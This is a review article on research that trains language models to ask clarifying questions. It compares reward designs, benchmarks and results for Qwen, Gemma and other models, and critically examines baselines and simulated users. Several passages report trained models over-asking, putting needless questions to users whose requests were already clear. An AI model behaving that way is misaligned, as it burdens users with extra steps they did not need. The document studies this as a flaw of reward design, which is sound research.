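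ACT (2025) trains on pairs of replies to the same message, one a clarifying question and the other an answer. The question is preferred if the message is ambiguous, and the answer if it is clear. This directly teaches the model whether to ask or answer, but it doesn't account for how informative a question is.

*Learning steerable clarification policies with collaborative self-play* (Berant et al., 2025) gives the model a numerical penalty for asking a question as an input and subtracts that penalty from the reward. An operator can then change how often the model asks by changing the penalty, which is not possible with most models trained to abstain.

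### Rewarding the information in a reply

Li and colleagues score each question separately with a method called CIGAsk. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The counterfactual information gain is

log P(correct answer | conversation with reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without reply).

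If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 1.39, and the reward for the question is 0.3 times that, or 0.42. The reward for "Could you provide more context?" is almost zero if the user only repeats the request. A second reward, for the decision to ask, adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 when it doesn't ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one.

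The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | F1 | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Supervised only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
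| With ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Both rewards help, but the last column also matters because only 16% of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, then in every 100 queries the full method asks a clarifying question for about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so around 60% of the users it questions didn't need a question. Compared with the version that uses information gain alone, it questions about 30 more users in every 100 and raises F1 by 0.059. If it asks each of them once, the extra questions are worthwhile only if answering one is less of a burden to the user than a loss of about 0.20 in F1.

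The same training on Gemma-2-9B gave a much better balance. The model asked a clarifying question on 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones, and its F1 was 0.774. Li and colleagues compare this F1 with the 0.726 that Berant and colleagues reported for the same base model. They also compare the 0.709 from a Zephyr-7B version with the 0.681 reported for ACT. The earlier papers tested their models differently, so small leads don't mean much. The baselines include three prompting methods but no confidence threshold.

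### Rubrics for missing details

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) presents *AskBench*, a benchmark with its own training method. *AskBench* makes clear queries ambiguous by having a language model remove details from them. For example, in an exam question about a 65-year-old diabetic with acute chest pain, the model might remove the age, the diabetes and the word "acute". The removed details become a rubric. Another model plays the user and reveals a detail only when the assistant asks for it.

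In training, the model gets a reward of 1 for a question that covers all of the missing details, 0.8 for one that covers some of them and −0.8 for one that covers none. It gets −2 for answering before the last turn. On the last turn, it gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

On 400 test conversations, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of conversations in which the model obtained every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. Prompting the model to ask a batch of questions first gave 49.1% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did not test a threshold either.

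Some of the gain probably comes from the model getting better at answering medical questions, rather than from asking for clarification. The trained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original exam questions, which leave nothing out, rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. That improvement would also help it on the damaged versions.

The reward also encourages over-asking. Every training query has something wrong with it, so the training data includes no case where answering at once is right. Taken literally, the reward penalizes an early answer (−2) more than a pointless question (−0.8), even if the user has already supplied everything. On a separate set of clear tasks, the trained model answered 62.5% without asking anything, down from 100%. The reported shares are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests this set contained only eight clear tasks. A second version, trained to correct false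 claims in the user's message, asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of the conversations designed for it.

### When one question is not enough

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, November 2026) tests models on conversations that need up to three clarifying questions. A shopper refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model gets a list of the items the shopper might mean. It can ask about one attribute at a time, such as brand, price or position on the rack. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

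All the trained methods started from a supervised Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to imitate an oracle, which knows the right item and always asks about the attribute that narrows the list most. GRPO then scored whole conversations. ArCHer also trained a critic, a network that estimates the value of each turn. The third method, BACE, kept the supervised model fixed, had it write both a question and an answer, and used reinforcement learning to train only a small component that chooses between them. The last two columns show how often each method found the right item after the same number of questions as the oracle.

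| Method | Average reward | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.938 | 86% | 48% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66% | 25% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62% | 20% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 56% |

GRPO and ArCHer made the supervised model worse on conversations that need several questions, mostly because they led it to answer too soon. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it doesn't distinguish a useful second question from a redundant one. In one of its five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training conversations.

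Khebour and Krishnaswamy included a threshold method that asked a question only when an untrained model's confidence in one item was below 0.6. It never asked unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 40% of the ambiguous conversations and scored 0.646. Always asking exactly one question scored 0.684, and never asking scored 0.584. These are weak baselines for judging the trained methods, because their model had not been trained on the task.

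More than 99% of BACE's decisions follow one rule, which is to ask while more than one item is still possible. A developer could write that rule by hand, since the system already keeps track of the remaining items. The rule is also nearly always right under the study's rewards. A question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points, and with several items left, a good question usually does. The study therefore tests whether models can keep asking useful questions, but gives little evidence about when they should stop to spare the user effort.

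### Waiting for more of the conversation

An assistant that listens to other people talk can sometimes get the missing information without asking. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) train a model to follow a conversation between a patient and an emergency crew. After every two utterances, the model either gives a diagnosis or waits. Waiting takes no effort from anyone, but a late diagnosis is less useful.

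The training data contain the final diagnosis but not the moment at which it became clear. The researchers estimate that moment by sampling eight diagnoses at each point in the conversation and finding the earliest point from which at least six of the eight are always right. They first train the model to wait until that point to give a diagnosis, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct diagnoses that come early and stay correct.

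The accuracy part of the reward is 1 for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one, and −1.5 for never giving one. Based on this part alone, giving a diagnosis is worthwhile when its probability p of being correct exceeds about 55%, since p − 4.5(1 − p) is then greater than −1.5.

The table shows results on 60 simulated emergencies, averaged over three runs.

| Method | First diagnosis correct | Correct at the end |
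|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence threshold of 0.5 | 53.9% | 75.6% |
| DoC, supervised stage only | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| DoC, both stages | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 82.8% | 80.0% |

The threshold model was nearly as good as the supervised one by the end, so they differed mostly in when each gave its first diagnosis. But the comparison is unfair to thresholds. A calibrated model that answers as soon as its confidence passes 50% will be right only slightly more than half the time at that moment, as this one was. A cut-off of 0.7 or 0.8, which Ge and colleagues did not report, would probably have made its first diagnosis later and more accurate.

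A clinician with emergency training reviewed one run of the model on all 60 cases and rated its behaviour helpful in 58% and harmful in 33%. The clinician could see the correct diagnoses while rating. Wrong diagnoses were the most common complaint, followed by bad timing.

### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users are usually more cooperative than customers. The scripted shopper in the November study always gives exact answers, and the simulated users used to train CIGAsk know the real request.

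Two papers tested simulated users that gave worse replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had their simulated user give replies such as "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time. REVOIR kept its advantage, though it was not designed to account for such replies. The prompted models' answers got visibly worse as these replies became more frequent. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, which played the user in training, with a 3-billion-parameter model. They checked eight conversations by hand, and the smaller model described the user's intention correctly in only one. The model trained with it asked clarifying questions for 46% of ambiguous queries instead of 87%, and F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677. A developer who trained on real conversations with careless replies might see a similar loss, because a good question earns little reward when the reply is wrong.

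Simulated users can also be too demanding. Nine people read conversations from the REVOIR tests and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Six of those ten answers conflicted with the user's intended meaning, so the readers may have missed a mistake. Either way, real users would probably send fewer corrections than simulated ones do.

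In Dai, He and colleagues' *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), an assistant talks to a simulated user with a vague goal, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and then must pick the intended task from 15 candidates. Fourteen models averaged 22% on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on coding. People in the assistant's place reached 48%, though the best model got 54% on shopping and 61% on coding. GPT-5.4 models usually committed to an answer within two turns, but asking more questions was not enough, since Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight turns and still found the right product only 16% of the time.

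CollabLLM's test with 201 people is still the best evidence that a model trained to ask can save real users time. The other studies also had to guess how much to penalize a model for asking a question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy set the penalty at 0.1, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set no penalty for messages within a word limit in one test and 0.0005 per question in the other. A shop could estimate the penalty better by asking a random half of its customers a question and counting how many leave without replying.
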